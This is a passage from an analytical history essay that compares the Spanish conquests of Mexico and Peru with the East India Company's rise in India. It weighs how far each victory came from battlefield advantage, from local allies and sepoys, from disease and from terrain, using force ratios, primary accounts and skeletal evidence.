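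The September battles support Townsend on this point. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for sixty years without breaking them, and it wanted the Spaniards as allies after several days under their fire. The Spaniards could recruit allies partly because they had an advantage in battle, and without it they would probably have been captured. But Hassig's view better explains why Tlaxcala offered an alliance to a force so close to defeat. Both views can be right about Mexico, since the Spaniards and their allies may each have been necessary.

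### Smallpox

Another objection is that disease, rather than arms or allies, explains the result. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with Narváez's expedition. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kokotajlo's essay, argued that European diseases had killed so many people, and left the Aztec army so weak and its chain of command so broken, that Cortés's success is weak evidence of military or technological superiority.

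Kokotajlo answered that the exact size of the population mattered little, because the Aztecs outnumbered the Spaniards by orders of magnitude with or without disease. Cortés needed local factions willing to help him overthrow the existing power. Kokotajlo also pointed to Asia, where Europeans made conquests without comparable help from disease. He at first conceded a caveat, that small groups can take over "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three history books on the subject.

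Brokmann writes that the epidemics cut the population by half. In numbers alone, such a loss would barely change the coalition count, because smallpox killed Tlaxcalans too. Suppose that, without smallpox, 160,000 defenders would have met 150,000 allies and 900 Spaniards. The coalition count would have been 1.06 defenders per attacker, and halving both Indigenous armies lowers it to 1.05. The core-force count, which includes only the Spaniards as attackers, drops much more, from 178 to 89, but is still very far from parity.

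The dates also support his argument. Barnett supposed that the diseases were already established when Cortés arrived, but the battles with Tlaxcala took place before smallpox reached Mexico, and Otumba before it reached Tenochtitlan that autumn. Disease therefore can't account for the Spaniards' survival in those battles. It could still have contributed a good deal to the outcome of the siege, when the crowded city was short of food and clean water and the besiegers could bring in fresh men.

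Barnett's point about command is harder to dismiss. Smallpox killed Cuitláhuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, after about eighty days in power. It also killed Maxixcatl, the Tlaxcalan king who had argued for the alliance, but only after the alliance was in place. The Aztecs lost their leader while they were trying to keep their tributaries from defecting, and his young successor had to win over cities that Cortés and the Tlaxcalans were already courting or attacking.

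## Peru, 1532–1537: Cajamarca without allies, Cusco and Lima with them

In Mexico the Spaniards almost always had some local help, so it is hard to know what they could have done alone. Francisco Pizarro's expedition to Peru allows a better comparison. In November 1532 his men attacked the Inca ruler Atahualpa without allied troops. Over the next five years Spaniards in Peru fought in towns, on open ground and in mountain passes, sometimes with thousands of local fighters and sometimes with few or none.

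The Incas were an ethnic group that ruled an empire. Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, estimates that only 100,000 Incas governed eight to ten million other people between southern Colombia and northern Chile. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire*, Inca military dominance held the conquered states loosely together. When Pizarro arrived, Atahualpa had just beaten his brother in a civil war, and an epidemic was spreading. Pizarro had many potential allies but had not yet recruited them.

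### Cajamarca

Pizarro took 168 Spaniards into the mountains to meet Atahualpa at the town of Cajamarca. Time's *Guns Germs and Steel by Jared Diamond* (2011) gives the odds as 476 to one, which matches the 80,000 Inca troops that PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel* places in camp near the town. Weapons and Warfare's *Spanish Conquest of Peru, 1532* mentions a report of 30,000, which would make the ratio 179 to one. Both ratios count only the core force, but the coalition ratios are the same because Pizarro had no auxiliaries. The army in the camp never fought, so neither ratio describes an actual battle.

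The Spaniards faced only the people Atahualpa brought into the town square. Weapons and Warfare gives him an escort of three or four thousand. Pizarro's brother Hernando, who was there, wrote a year later that there were five or six thousand, unarmed except for small clubs, slings and bags of stones under their shirts. So Atahualpa had 18 to 36 people in the square for each Spaniard, most of them attendants with few weapons or none, while tens of thousands of his soldiers waited outside.

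The Spaniards hid in the buildings around the square, then charged with horses and guns. They captured Atahualpa within minutes. No Spaniard died, and Deseret News' *This week in history Pizarro defeats the Inca at Cajamarca* (2013) calls the day "more massacre than battle". PBS puts the Inca dead at more than 7,000, while Francisco de Jerez, Pizarro's secretary, put them at 2,000. The higher figure exceeds even Hernando's estimate of the escort, so either it is wrong or the horsemen killed many people who were fleeing across the plain.

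We cannot infer the battlefield edge from these figures. Under Lanchester's linear law, the exchange ratio equals the killing rate of one side's soldiers divided by that of the other's, so it is a reasonable measure of the edge when both sides are able to fight. At Cajamarca the escort's killing rate was close to zero because it had no warning, hardly any weapons and no room to use them. Any armed force, even Andean warriors with stone clubs, would have had an enormous exchange ratio if it had sprung the same trap.

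Spanish equipment probably still helped. Clubmen on foot might have been too slow to reach Atahualpa's litter before his attendants got him away, and none of the Incas in the square had seen a cavalry charge. Adam Herring, a specialist in pre-Columbian art quoted by SMU, says that the Incas were overconfident and "didn't understand the tactical violence of horses and metal weapons". Some of that advantage came from novelty, though, which the Spaniards could use only once against the same people.

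Capturing Atahualpa let 168 Spaniards control a large army through its commander for eight months, without defeating it or winning it over. Kokotajlo suggests that the troops outside backed away because the weapons confused them and an attack would have endangered their ruler's life. Atahualpa's orders kept the Spaniards safe and brought them a roomful of gold, and then they executed him. Kokotajlo credits the Spaniards' success to cunning and experience, since Pizarro seems to have copied what Cortés did with Moctezuma. Atahualpa knew nothing of Moctezuma, so he had less reason to expect the tactic.

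### The allies Pizarro found afterwards

After Atahualpa's death, Pizarro could no longer control the empire through a hostage. The Spaniards took Cusco, the capital, in alliance with Atahualpa's Inca enemies and installed Manco Inca, a young prince, as a puppet emperor. According to HistoryNet, Manco fought beside Spanish troops against Quisquis, one of Atahualpa's generals. In the north, the Cañari, whom the Incas had conquered, also joined the Spaniards. At Teocajas, in what is now Ecuador, some 200 Spaniards and 3,000 Cañari fought about 50,000 warriors to a draw. The Spaniards alone were outnumbered about 250 to one, but including the Cañari reduces the ratio to about 16 to one.

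The best-documented allies are the Huanca, a people of the Mantaro valley in the central highlands. In the early 1970s the Peruvian historian Waldemar Espinoza Soriano published three petitions, dated 1558, 1560 and 1561, in which Huanca lords asked the Spanish crown for rewards. The petitions list, stage by stage from the time of Cajamarca, the warriors and porters the Huanca had sent with the Spaniards, and the llamas, maize, cloth and other goods they had handed over. The Huanca apparently took the lists from quipus, the knotted cords on which Andean officials kept accounts.

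The Huanca had the same reason to exaggerate as the towns that petitioned the crown in Mexico, but an itemised account is harder to invent than a round number. Their long lists of food and animals also record a kind of help that battle narratives rarely mention. An expedition of a few hundred people with access to a friendly valley's storehouses can stay in the field for months, whereas the Spaniards who fought Tlaxcala in 1519 risked running out of food within days.

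### Cusco, 1536

In 1536 Manco, the Spaniards' most important ally, turned on them. He escaped from Cusco and called up warriors from across the empire, after preparations that neither the Spaniards nor their Indigenous spies had noticed. HistoryNet counts 196 Spaniards in the city, 86 of them mounted, with about 500 Chachapoya and Cañari allies and a handful of African and Morisco slaves. It estimates Manco's army at 100,000 to 200,000.

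That gives a ratio of between 510 and 1,020 to one without the allies, and between 144 and 287 to one with them. Cusco therefore counts against the claim that allies always turn long odds into even ones. Even if there were 5,000 allies rather than 500, the defenders, who held the city, would have faced between 19 and 38 opponents each.

The figure for the besiegers is somewhat suspect because it ultimately comes from survivors of the siege, who had every reason to exaggerate the enemy's numbers. HistoryNet itself calls an army of this size a stupendous feat of organisation. But even a much smaller army would have greatly outnumbered the 700 defenders. The besieging army was also a coalition. If the ethnic Incas numbered 100,000 and a quarter of them were men of fighting age, they could have supplied at most 25,000 warriors, so at least three quarters of the besiegers came from subject peoples.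 At the start of the rising, Manco was much better than the Spaniards at recruiting fighters.

Manco was slow to use this advantage. While 70 horsemen were away looking for him in the Yucay valley, the rest of the garrison probably could not have withstood an assault. The high priest, Villac Umu, urged an immediate attack. But Manco had seen Spanish cavalry fight and preferred to wait for every contingent to arrive, which gave the horsemen time to return to the city. He attacked on 6 May.

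By then his men had found several ways to counter the horses. They dug pits in the farming terraces, flooded the flat land above the city and blocked the streets with wicker barricades. They threw bolas, stones joined by cords, to tangle the horses' legs. Slingers and archers set the thatched roofs alight with red-hot stones and burning arrows, and once the roofs had fallen in, warriors ran along the tops of the walls, out of the riders' reach.

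The Spaniards held two stone buildings on the main square, and their three cavalry units charged repeatedly to break up attacks. Allies and slaves kept them alive at several points. Africans stationed on the roof of one building seem to have put out the fire that would have driven everyone into the street. When warriors pushed a wall over on Alonso de Toro and his horsemen, the auxiliaries fought off the attackers and pulled the stunned Spaniards out.

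The garrison then attacked Saqsaywaman, the fortress above the city, at night, when the Incas were reluctant to fight. The auxiliaries, who had probably built the scaling ladders, climbed them behind the Spaniards. Horses were no use on the walls. The defenders held out until they ran short of water, stones and arrows.

HistoryNet puts the losses up to this point at 2,000 to 4,000 of Manco's troops, about 35 Spaniards, two African slaves and an unknown number of auxiliaries. That is 57 to 114 attackers killed for each dead Spaniard. The ratio for the whole garrison must have been lower. If 100 auxiliaries died, for example, it would be 15 to 29 attackers for each dead defender.

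Even the lower range points to a large battlefield edge, and unlike in the massacre at Cajamarca, the Spaniards had it against opponents who were armed, prepared and familiar with Spanish methods. But the edge was too small for killing alone to explain the result. At the recorded rate of loss, the 196 Spaniards would have killed between 11,000 and 22,000 people before all dying themselves, and most of the besiegers would still have been alive.

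The gap narrows if one counts the men engaged instead of the men present. Cusco's streets were wide enough for only two horses abreast, so tens of thousands of warriors could not have reached the fighting. A long siege also helped the garrison, because most Inca soldiers were farmers or herders serving temporarily. Kokotajlo writes that their morale and loyalty dwindled. The siege lasted until 1537, when Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's partner and later his rival, returned from Chile with several hundred Spaniards.

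### Lima and the army from Huaylas

In August 1536 Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui attacked Lima, which Pizarro had founded on the coast the year before. *The Great Inca Rebellion*, a 2007 television documentary by NOVA and National Geographic, compares two versions of what followed. In the Spanish chronicles' version, as told in the programme's transcript (Coconote's *Insights on the Inca Conquest*), tens of thousands of warriors closed in on a few hundred Spaniards. Pizarro risked everything on a cavalry charge, which cut through to Quizo's litter and killed him, and the leaderless army fled.

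The second version comes from a lawsuit in which Pizarro's heirs, years later, asked the crown to compensate them for the cost of defending Lima. The crown brought Indigenous witnesses to contest the claim, and the historian Efraín Trelles reports their testimony in the programme. The witnesses said that the attackers numbered in the thousands and that there had been skirmishes but no great battle or heroic charge. They also said that most of the fighting was between Indigenous troops, large numbers of whom protected the Spaniards who took part.

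These witnesses are no more neutral than the chroniclers, because the crown wanted to pay less and benefited from testimony that the siege was small and cheap. Still, the two versions imply very different odds. If Pizarro had 300 men, 30,000 attackers would have outnumbered them by 100 to one and 3,000 by ten to one, not counting any allies on the Spanish side.

Quizo's men were already entering the streets when they suddenly withdrew, which baffled the Spaniards. A document that the ethnohistorian María Rostworowski found in the Archive of the Indies in Seville may explain why. Pizarro lived with a young noblewoman, Quispe Sisa, whose mother was a chief in the highland province of Huaylas. According to the document, Quispe Sisa sent runners to her mother during the siege, and her mother sent a large army.

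In Rostworowski's account, unlike the court testimony, Pizarro ordered a cavalry charge, but the riders turned back when their horses began breaking their ankles on the stones of a dry riverbed. The programme describes the Huaylas army only as large, so the coalition's total strength at Lima can't be calculated. If that army was close to the size of Quizo's force, the odds were roughly even because of a family connection rather than the cavalry.

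Quispe Sisa and her mother raised this army. The nobles of Huaylas had sought a relationship with Pizarro for their own reasons and offered him Quispe Sisa. He gained the alliance mostly by accepting their offer, much as Cortés had with Tlaxcala.

### The skeletons of Puruchuco

Archaeologists have found the remains of some people who may have died in this fighting. In *Violence and weapon‐related trauma at Puruchuco‐Huaquerones, Peru*, Murphy, Gaither and colleagues (2010) examined the remains of 258 people over 15 from two cemeteries near Lima, which date from about 1470 to 1540. Of these people, 48 (18.6 percent) had perimortem injuries, meaning damage to bone that shows no healing and so happened around the time of death.

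The rate was 25 percent in the cemetery 57AS03 and 13 percent in the other, Huaquerones. World Archaeology's *Incas under fire* gives the Huaquerones figure as 18 of 138 skeletons, which leaves 30 of 120 for 57AS03. A difference that large would occur by chance about once in seventy times, so something had probably happened to the people of 57AS03 but not to their neighbours. Many of them lay in shallow graves, wrapped in plain cloth and sprawled at odd angles, whereas Inca custom was to bury the dead crouching and facing the rising sun.

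The researchers matched wounds to weapons by their shape. One skull had three small rectangular holes in the back, which resembled wounds made by steel-spiked weapons on bodies from an English battlefield cemetery of 1461. Stone clubs do not make such holes. Another skull had a round hole with the punched-out plug of bone still inside. Ordinary X-rays showed no metal, but forensic scientists using a scanning electron microscope found tiny particles of iron around the hole and on the plug. The plug also had a curved imprint like that of a musket ball. They concluded that their findings were consistent with a gunshot. Most of the other head injuries came from blunt blows, and the scientists found Inca maces in a Lima museum that fitted some of these injuries.

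NOVA's *The Producer's Story* reports that only three of 70 individuals in the cemetery show clear signs of death by Spanish weapons, and concludes that other Indigenous people killed most of the rest. But clubs did not necessarily kill the other 67. If the 70 belong to the 120 skeletons of 57AS03, at most 30 of them had any perimortem injury, and the bones of the others show no cause of death. Pringle (2010), in *Francisco Pizarro's Forgotten Army*, makes a larger error by treating all 258 people as victims of extreme violence.

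Bones are also a biased record of weapons. A fatal mace blow usually breaks bone, but a sword or lance can kill through the belly or throat and leave the skeleton intact. The researchers were surprised to find no sword injuries. Murphy suggests in World Archaeology that many of Pizarro's men were fortune-seekers and not soldiers, but deaths from soft-tissue wounds could also explain some of the absence. Either way, the sample probably understates the share of deaths caused by steel weapons.

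A club wound does not show who held the club. Spaniards could have picked up local weapons, as Pringle points out, and horses may have crushed some of the bones. Andeans probably wielded most of the clubs, but they need not have been Pizarro's allies. At Huaquerones, 13 percent of the dead had perimortem injuries from Andean weapons, and Murphy thinks fights between local communities may explain them. The same rate at 57AS03 would account for about 16 of the 30 injured people there.

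The link between the skeletons and the siege is itself inferred from the date of the burials and the type of wounds. Murphy (2007), in *Grave Analysis*, says only that these people "probably" died in it. The skeletons fit the witnesses' account of Indigenous troops fighting each other around Lima better than they fit a battle won with Spanish lances. They don't show how many allies Pizarro had or what share of the killing the allies did.

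### Guilmartin's case for steel and horses

In *The Cutting Edge* (1991), an essay on the invasion from 1532 to 1539, the military historian John Guilmartin makes the best-known argument that the Spaniards' own fighting power decided the war. In a passage quoted by Far Outliers (2012), he grants that no single factor explains Spanish success in combat, but argues that the other advantages took effect within a "tactical matrix" that depended on hand-held steel weapons. On this view, horses, guns and discipline helped so much because the men who had them could also kill quickly at close range.

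The equipment supports his view. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* explains that Inca clubs could batter a Spaniard in a steel helmet and mail but rarely killed him, while the Incas' quilted armour offered no protection against steel blades. Guns mattered much less because Pizarro had only a dozen and they were slow to load. Horses let the Spaniards choose when to fight and catch anyone who ran, and European infantry had needed centuries to learn how to stop cavalry.

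The siege of Cusco is Guilmartin's strongest evidence. Fewer than 200 Spaniards with a modest number of allies survived against a huge army that knew what to expect of them, and they inflicted far heavier losses than they suffered. Counting allies does not explain this outcome, which challenges the view that the Spaniards were ordinary fighters who succeeded because they had many allies.

The strongest evidence against Kokotajlo comes from the mountain passes. During the rising, Pizarro sent help from the coast to Cusco, and Kokotajlo writes that Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Histories of the war usually say that the first two, under Gonzalo de Tapia and Diego Pizarro, had about 70 and 60 men. Tapia's men were all on horseback. Quizo's warriors let the columns enter narrow gorges, blocked both ends, and rolled boulders down on them. These two columns alone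 lost several times as many Spaniards as had died in the fighting at Cusco and Saqsaywaman. They had the same swords, armour and horses as the men in the city, but their lances could not reach attackers on the cliffs.

The Spaniards suffered a milder defeat at Ollantaytambo, a fortified town northwest of Cusco. Hernando Pizarro led about 100 Spaniards there, most of them mounted, probably in January 1537, to capture Manco. Manco's men shot down at them from steep stone terraces and diverted a river onto the plain, where the horses floundered in the water. Hernando retreated to Cusco overnight. Popular summaries give him 30,000 auxiliaries against at least 30,000 defenders, but these figures are weak, and 30,000 is hard to reconcile with the 500 allies of the previous May unless a great many people had changed sides in between. If the figures are roughly right, Hernando lost with close to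 even numbers.

| Fight | Spaniards | Auxiliaries | Opponents | Core-force count | Coalition count | Result for the Spaniards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cajamarca, in the square | 168 | none | 3,000–6,000, mostly unarmed | 18–36 | 18–36 | Captured Atahualpa |
| Cajamarca, army in camp | 168 | none | 30,000–80,000 | 179–476 | 179–476 | No battle |
| Cusco | 196 | about 500 | 100,000–200,000 | 510–1,020 | 144–287 | Held the city |
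| Lima, chronicles | a few hundred | not given | tens of thousands | roughly 100 | unknown | Held the city |
| Lima, court witnesses | a few hundred | "large numbers" | thousands | roughly 10 | unknown | Held the city |
| First two relief columns | about 130 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | Destroyed |
| Ollantaytambo | about 100 | 30,000 (doubtful) | 30,000 or more (doubtful) | 300 or more | 1 or more | Retreated |

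Terrain predicts who won better than either the core-force count or the coalition count. The Spaniards succeeded at Cusco although they were heavily outnumbered by both counts, and failed at Ollantaytambo, where the armies may have been nearly equal in size. A few dozen riders could break up an attack by a much larger force if their horses had room to run, even just the length of a street or across a square, but without that room the Spaniards were in serious trouble. The main exception is the night assault on Saqsaywaman, where the Spaniards had surprise and ladders, and the fortress had no water.

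Restall ranks the long steel sword above both the gun and the horse, according to *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education. The reviewer accepts the sword's value but finds Restall less convincing when he plays down the Spaniards' other weapons. The effect of terrain on the fighting in Peru favours the reviewer's view. Swords work as well in a gorge as on a plain, so if they had been the main advantage, the relief columns and the men at Ollantaytambo should have done better than they did.

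The Spanish edge that Guilmartin describes was therefore real and sometimes very large, but it depended on conditions that a capable enemy could deny, and Manco had learned to deny them within four years of Cajamarca. But to retake his capital he had to leave the mountains, and both Cusco and Lima had open ground where the Spaniards could use their horses. To move between the two cities, the Spaniards had to cross mountains where Manco's warriors could trap them, and they needed people like the Huanca to feed them while they waited.

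## India, 1757–1857: Plassey and the East India Company's Indian soldiers

We know the attackers' numbers at Plassey, in Bengal, to within a few hundred, whereas the Spaniards' allies in Mexico and Peru are hard to count. The uncertainty at Plassey is about how many defenders to count, because most of the army that faced Robert Clive on 23 June 1757 served under commanders who had already made terms with him.

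Clive led the troops of the English East India Company, a trading corporation with fortified settlements at Madras, Bombay and Calcutta. His opponent was Siraj-ud-Daulah, the Nawab (ruler) of Bengal, which was nominally a province of the collapsing Mughal Empire. The Nawab had captured Calcutta in 1756 after the Company refused to stop strengthening its defences. Clive retook it in January 1757 and in June marched towards the Nawab's capital, Murshidabad.

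### Present and engaged at Plassey

Clive's report to the Company, in *The Battle of Plassey, 1757*, gives his own strength as about 1,000 Europeans and 2,000 sepoys (Indian infantrymen in the Company's pay), and the Nawab's as 15,000 horse and 35,000 foot, with more than forty cannon. The National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey* has almost the same figures, with about 800 Europeans, 2,100 sepoys and some 50,000 opponents. Other accounts put the Nawab's army as high as 68,000. Clive had the usual reasons to exaggerate the enemy's numbers, but even 50,000 gives a core-force count of 50 to one, with only his Europeans included, and a coalition count of about 17 to one, with the sepoys added.

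Clive's men occupied a mango grove surrounded by a mud bank. Some fifty French gunners faced them, with about 5,000 cavalry and 7,000 infantry behind the gunners under Mir Madan, the Nawab's most loyal general. The rest of the army curved around the eastern side of the grove in three divisions under Mir Jafar, Yar Lutf Khan and Rai Durlabh, who were all part of a plot to put Mir Jafar on the throne. EBSCO's *Battle of Plassey* places the vast majority of the Nawab's troops in this arc.

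If Mir Madan's 12,000 did the fighting, the other 38,000, about three quarters of the army, stood idle. The core-force count then falls from 50 to 12 and the coalition count from 17 to 4. These numbers are rough because some of the guns in the arc probably fired during the morning, many of Mir Madan's men never came within musket range, and Clive's soldiers spent hours sitting behind the bank.

The two sides exchanged cannon fire from about eight o'clock without much result. Around noon a rainstorm soaked the Nawab's powder, while the Company's gunners kept theirs dry under tarpaulins. Mir Madan's cavalry charged, apparently expecting Clive's guns to be useless too. The guns drove them back, and Mir Madan died. The Nawab then sent for Mir Jafar, threw his turban on the ground and begged him to defend it. Mir Jafar promised he would, then left and wrote to Clive urging him to attack. Rai Durlabh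 advised the Nawab to go back to Murshidabad. The Nawab ordered a general withdrawal and, at about two o'clock, rode off with 2,000 horsemen. Clive's men took the camp that afternoon.

Clive reported 22 killed and 50 wounded on his side and about 500 killed on the Nawab's, an exchange ratio of 23 to 1 in deaths alone. The National Army Museum treats the 500 as casualties, which would include the wounded and lower the ratio to about 7 to 1. Either way, the Nawab's army lost at most 4 percent of the 12,000 men who fought, or 1 percent of the 50,000 present. It gave up its camp and artillery because the Nawab fled, on the advice of an officer who was plotting against him, and not because of these losses.

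### How much the plot mattered

Clive's actions before the battle suggest he did not think each of his soldiers could match seventeen of the enemy. On 21 June he asked twenty officers whether to attack at once or dig in and look for Indian allies. Thirteen, including Clive, voted against attacking immediately. He changed his mind within hours, according to some accounts because an encouraging letter had arrived from Mir Jafar. Even then, he wrote back that he would make peace with the Nawab if Mir Jafar failed to join him.

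Mir Jafar never joined Clive in the battle. He had sworn an oath to the Nawab and signed a treaty with the Company, and by standing still he could wait before deciding which to honour. In the afternoon, when his division drifted towards the grove, the Company's officers thought he meant to take their baggage and sent a party with a field gun to keep him away. His message from the battlefield reached Clive only that evening.

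Under the coalition count, Mir Jafar's troops were neutral. If they had joined Clive, he would have had 41,000 men against 12,000. Because they held back, he was outnumbered four to one instead of seventeen to one. Holding back was also easier to arrange than a defection, because a commander who does so can deny betraying anyone until he knows who has won.

Clive might have won without the plot. On 4 February, before the plot began, he led about 2,150 men through thick fog into the Nawab's camp outside Calcutta. He lost 57 killed and 137 wounded, and the Nawab lost roughly 600 men. The Company's soldiers fought their way out, and within a week the frightened Nawab had signed a treaty that restored the Company's privileges. Clive's force thus had a battlefield advantage over an army whose commanders had made no bargain with him. But the attack never reached the Nawab's quarters, and he kept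 his throne and most of his army.

Historians disagree about who recruited whom. Clive wrote that some of the Nawab's principal officers had approached the Company with a plan to dethrone him. In the National Army Museum's account, Clive and the Jagat Seths, Bengal's leading bankers, secretly offered Mir Jafar the throne. The Daily Star's *The Road to Plassey* argues, against the usual view, that the British engineered the conspiracy and drew in an influential part of the court. Plassey is good evidence of a recruitment edge if that is right, but if Clive's version is right, he mostly accepted an invitation, as Cortés did from Tlaxcala. Clive had reason to favor his version, because deposing the Nawab looked better if the Nawab's own officers had asked for it.

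The Nawab's conduct had made either version possible. According to one story, he had slapped the head of the banking house in open court, and his officers refused to march until he released the man from prison. In June 1757 his troops refused to leave for Plassey until he paid the wages he owed them. The plotters had enough grievances of their own, but they needed an army that the Nawab did not control, and the Company had one nearby.

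### Buxar, where the other side fought

Mir Jafar became Nawab and soon found he could not govern without the Company. It replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, then fell out with him too and drove him from Bengal. In October 1764 Mir Qasim's allies, the Nawab of Awadh and the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II, fought the Company's army at Buxar, further up the Ganges. No commander kept most of their troops out of the battle, as Mir Jafar had at Plassey, although the allies coordinated badly and some contingents probably did little.

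The Company's force under Major Hector Munro is usually given as 857 Europeans, 5,297 sepoys and 918 Indian cavalry. It faced about 40,000 men.

| Battle | Europeans | Indian troops of the Company | Opponents | Core-force count | Coalition count | Outcome count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plassey, troops present | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 | 50 | 17 | 52 |
| Plassey, troops engaged | 1,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
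| Buxar | 857 | 6,215 | 40,000 | 47 | 5.7 | 54 |

Buxar resembles the popular version of Plassey by the core-force count, but the Company's losses were much heavier. It had 289 killed and 499 wounded, about 11 percent of its men, compared with 2 percent at Plassey. Its opponents had about 2,000 killed and 4,000 wounded, or 15 percent. They therefore fought hard, but the Company, though outnumbered almost six to one, killed about seven of them for each of its own men killed.

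That is better evidence of a battlefield edge than anything at Plassey. But the army with the edge was 88 percent Indian, so European superiority probably doesn't explain it. J. R. Seeley, Regius Professor of Modern History at Cambridge, extended this reasoning to the whole conquest.

### Seeley's argument

In *The expansion of England*, lectures published in 1883, Seeley pointed out that Britain won control of a territory in India with 200 million inhabitants in the same decades that it failed to hold three million of its own colonists in America. Spain had also failed to subdue the small Dutch provinces in eighty years of war. His audience already had a flattering explanation, that British troops must be better soldiers because they had beaten great odds at Plassey and in a hundred other battles.

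He first granted, for the sake of argument, that one Englishman was worth ten or twenty Indians. But England had only about twelve million people when the conquest began, and it was fighting major wars elsewhere. The Indian wars added nothing to the national debt and caused no noticeable drain of men. Yet in 1818, three years after Waterloo, the Company had more than 100,000 men in the field against the Marathas. Even a twenty-to-one advantage in fighting ability could not explain how it raised an army of that size.

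The explanation was that most of its soldiers were Indian. Seeley gave the following totals:

| Year | Europeans | Indians | European share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | 9,000 | 45,000 | 17% |
| 1808 | 25,000 | 130,000 | 16% |
| 1857 | 45,000 | 235,000 | 16% |
| about 1883 | 65,000 | 135,000 | about a third |

He usually described the army as one-fifth English and four-fifths Indian. His own figures for the period before 1857 show five Indians for every European, which makes the army about five-sixths Indian. The proportion barely changed while the army grew fivefold.

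Seeley noted that sepoys outnumbered Europeans in almost all the Company's early battles, and he found no reports that they had fought badly. English historians had failed to notice them. He argued that where the Company's troops won while outnumbered ten to one, anyone who credits each Englishman with beating ten Indians must give each sepoy the same credit. He therefore attributed the difference between the armies to discipline, military science and often leadership. Seeley quoted James Mill's older summary, that Indian armies were weak against European discipline and that Europeans could easily teach this discipline to Indians. Mill added that the French had discovered both facts first.

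This step has a gap, because from a victory at ten to one we can infer only the average quality of a mixed army, and many combinations of good Europeans and mediocre sepoys could produce the same average. At Buxar, if the Company's Indian troops had been no better than their opponents, an even fight under the linear law would have required each European to be worth about 40 men. That is hard to believe, so the sepoys were probably better than their opponents, but they could have been much better and still not as good as the Europeans beside them.

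Other evidence supports Seeley's conclusion, if not his inference. According to figures that History Moments (2016) reproduces, Europeans made up about a third of the Company's force at Plassey and suffered 23 of its 72 casualties, so the sepoys were not sheltering behind them. In November 1759, at Biderra, near Chinsurah, the Company's 370 Europeans and 800 sepoys fought a Dutch expedition of 700 Europeans and 800 Malays. The Dutch would have been much the stronger side if a European had been worth ten of anyone else, but they lost almost their whole force. This battle alone cannot settle the matter, because the Dutch had also lost their ships the day before and the Company's commander had field guns.

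Seeley thought it wrong to say that the English nation had conquered the nations of India, even if the English did fight better than the sepoys. A mostly Indian army had done it, so he said that India "has rather conquered herself". He immediately withdrew this phrase too, because it implied that India was a political unit. In his view "there was no India", only a geographical region where most people's loyalty extended no further than their village. Foreign dynasties had ruled much of it for centuries. A soldier who took the Company's pay to fight another ruler's army did not think he was betraying his country to foreigners.

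Seeley compared this with Napoleon's conquests in Germany to show how unusual it was. Napoleon set Bavaria against Austria by treaty with Bavaria's ruler, not by hiring individual Germans to conquer Germany. A closer parallel would be an English invasion of France in which the invaders hired enough Frenchmen to take the country. Seeley's audience would have found this absurd, but he argued that it would have been quite possible if the French had never developed a national feeling.

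Seeley concluded that the conquest was an "internal revolution" in which one of several armed powers prevailed after the Mughal Empire fell apart. Hyder Ali, a soldier of fortune, had made himself ruler of Mysore after starting with far less than the Company had. Seeley argued that if Parsi merchants in Bombay had raised troops to protect their trade and ended up ruling India, nobody would have called it a foreign conquest.

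Seeley thought that leaving India would be an inexcusable crime and that the country could not produce a stable government by itself, so a picture of universal anarchy was useful to him. Bengal in 1757 does not fit that picture well. It had a large army, a rich treasury and bankers who could finance a change of ruler. The Nawab's commanders deserted him in favour of another Bengali nobleman and expected the state to continue under its new ruler. The lack of national feeling helps explain why they would work with the Company, but they had not agreed to Company rule.

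The Parsi comparison also leaves out the Company's connection with Britain. Seeley acknowledged that the Company could call on royal troops, British generals and the credit of a great European power. Royal troops of the 39th Regiment fought at Plassey. His hypothetical merchants would have had none of this support, and no navy to keep European rivals away.

### Were the sepoys allies?

Unlike the Tlaxcalans, the sepoys were mercenaries. The Company enlisted them as individuals, drilled them, put them under European officers and paid them wages. No Indian government could recall them. When discipline failed, the Company used terror. Shortly before Buxar, Munro had the leaders of a mutinous battalion tied to cannon and blown apart.

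Kokotajlo only imagined Cortés training and arming local soldiers. The Company did this on a vast scale, but it stayed to command them. Its advantage in battle is therefore hard to separate from its advantage in recruitment. It recruited sepoys and used its military skill to make them better soldiers than most of the men they fought, which the allies in the worked example were not.

Other armies could copy the drill, however. The French had used it first, and by the late eighteenth century several Indian rulers were hiring European officers to train their own infantry. At Assaye in 1803, battalions trained this way for the Maratha ruler Scindia inflicted more than 1,500 casualties on Arthur Wellesley's much smaller army before he beat them. The British had offered to provide for British officers who left Scindia's service, and a number of them accepted. As the gap in training narrowed, the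 ability to pay soldiers and retain officers mattered more.

In 1765 Clive obtained from the emperor the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes and customs, which gave the Company an advantage that was difficult to match. According to the National Army Museum, this revenue paid for Indian goods to export to Britain, while Clive trained the Company's army on European lines. Taxes from one conquered province could now pay the soldiers who conquered the next, which is why, as Seeley observed, the wars cost the British taxpayer nothing. He also pointed out that a corporation cannot die in battle or of a fever. The Company could replace a governor who died, whereas an Indian ruler's death could set off a war among his heirs. The French and British had first gained influence in southern India by backing rival claimants in such wars.

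The European core of the army depended on pay too, and ethnic solidarity was evidently not enough to hold it together either. Some of the Company's first European soldiers in Madras had been smuggled aboard ship in England by crimps, who procured recruits by trickery or force. In 1766, when Clive cut the field allowance of his officers in Bengal, about 200 of them agreed to resign together.

### The rebellion of 1857

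In May 1857 sepoys at Meerut rose against their officers and marched south-west to Delhi, the old Mughal capital. They had heard that the cartridges for a new rifle were greased with cow and pig fat, which would defile both Hindus and Muslims. They also resented the loss of allowances, and many came from Awadh, which the Company had annexed the year before. Most of the Bengal army's regular infantry regiments rebelled or were disarmed by British officers who feared they would rebel.

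Only some of the Company's 235,000 Indian soldiers mutinied. The Company kept separate armies for Bengal, Madras and Bombay, which recruited from different regions. The Madras army stayed almost entirely loyal, and only a few Bombay regiments mutinied. In the Punjab, the British disarmed doubtful Bengal regiments and quickly raised new ones from Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims and Pathans. The Company had conquered the Punjab only eight years earlier, with an army that included many Bengal sepoys, so Punjabi soldiers had little reason to help the sepoys when they could earn pay and plunder by fighting for the British.

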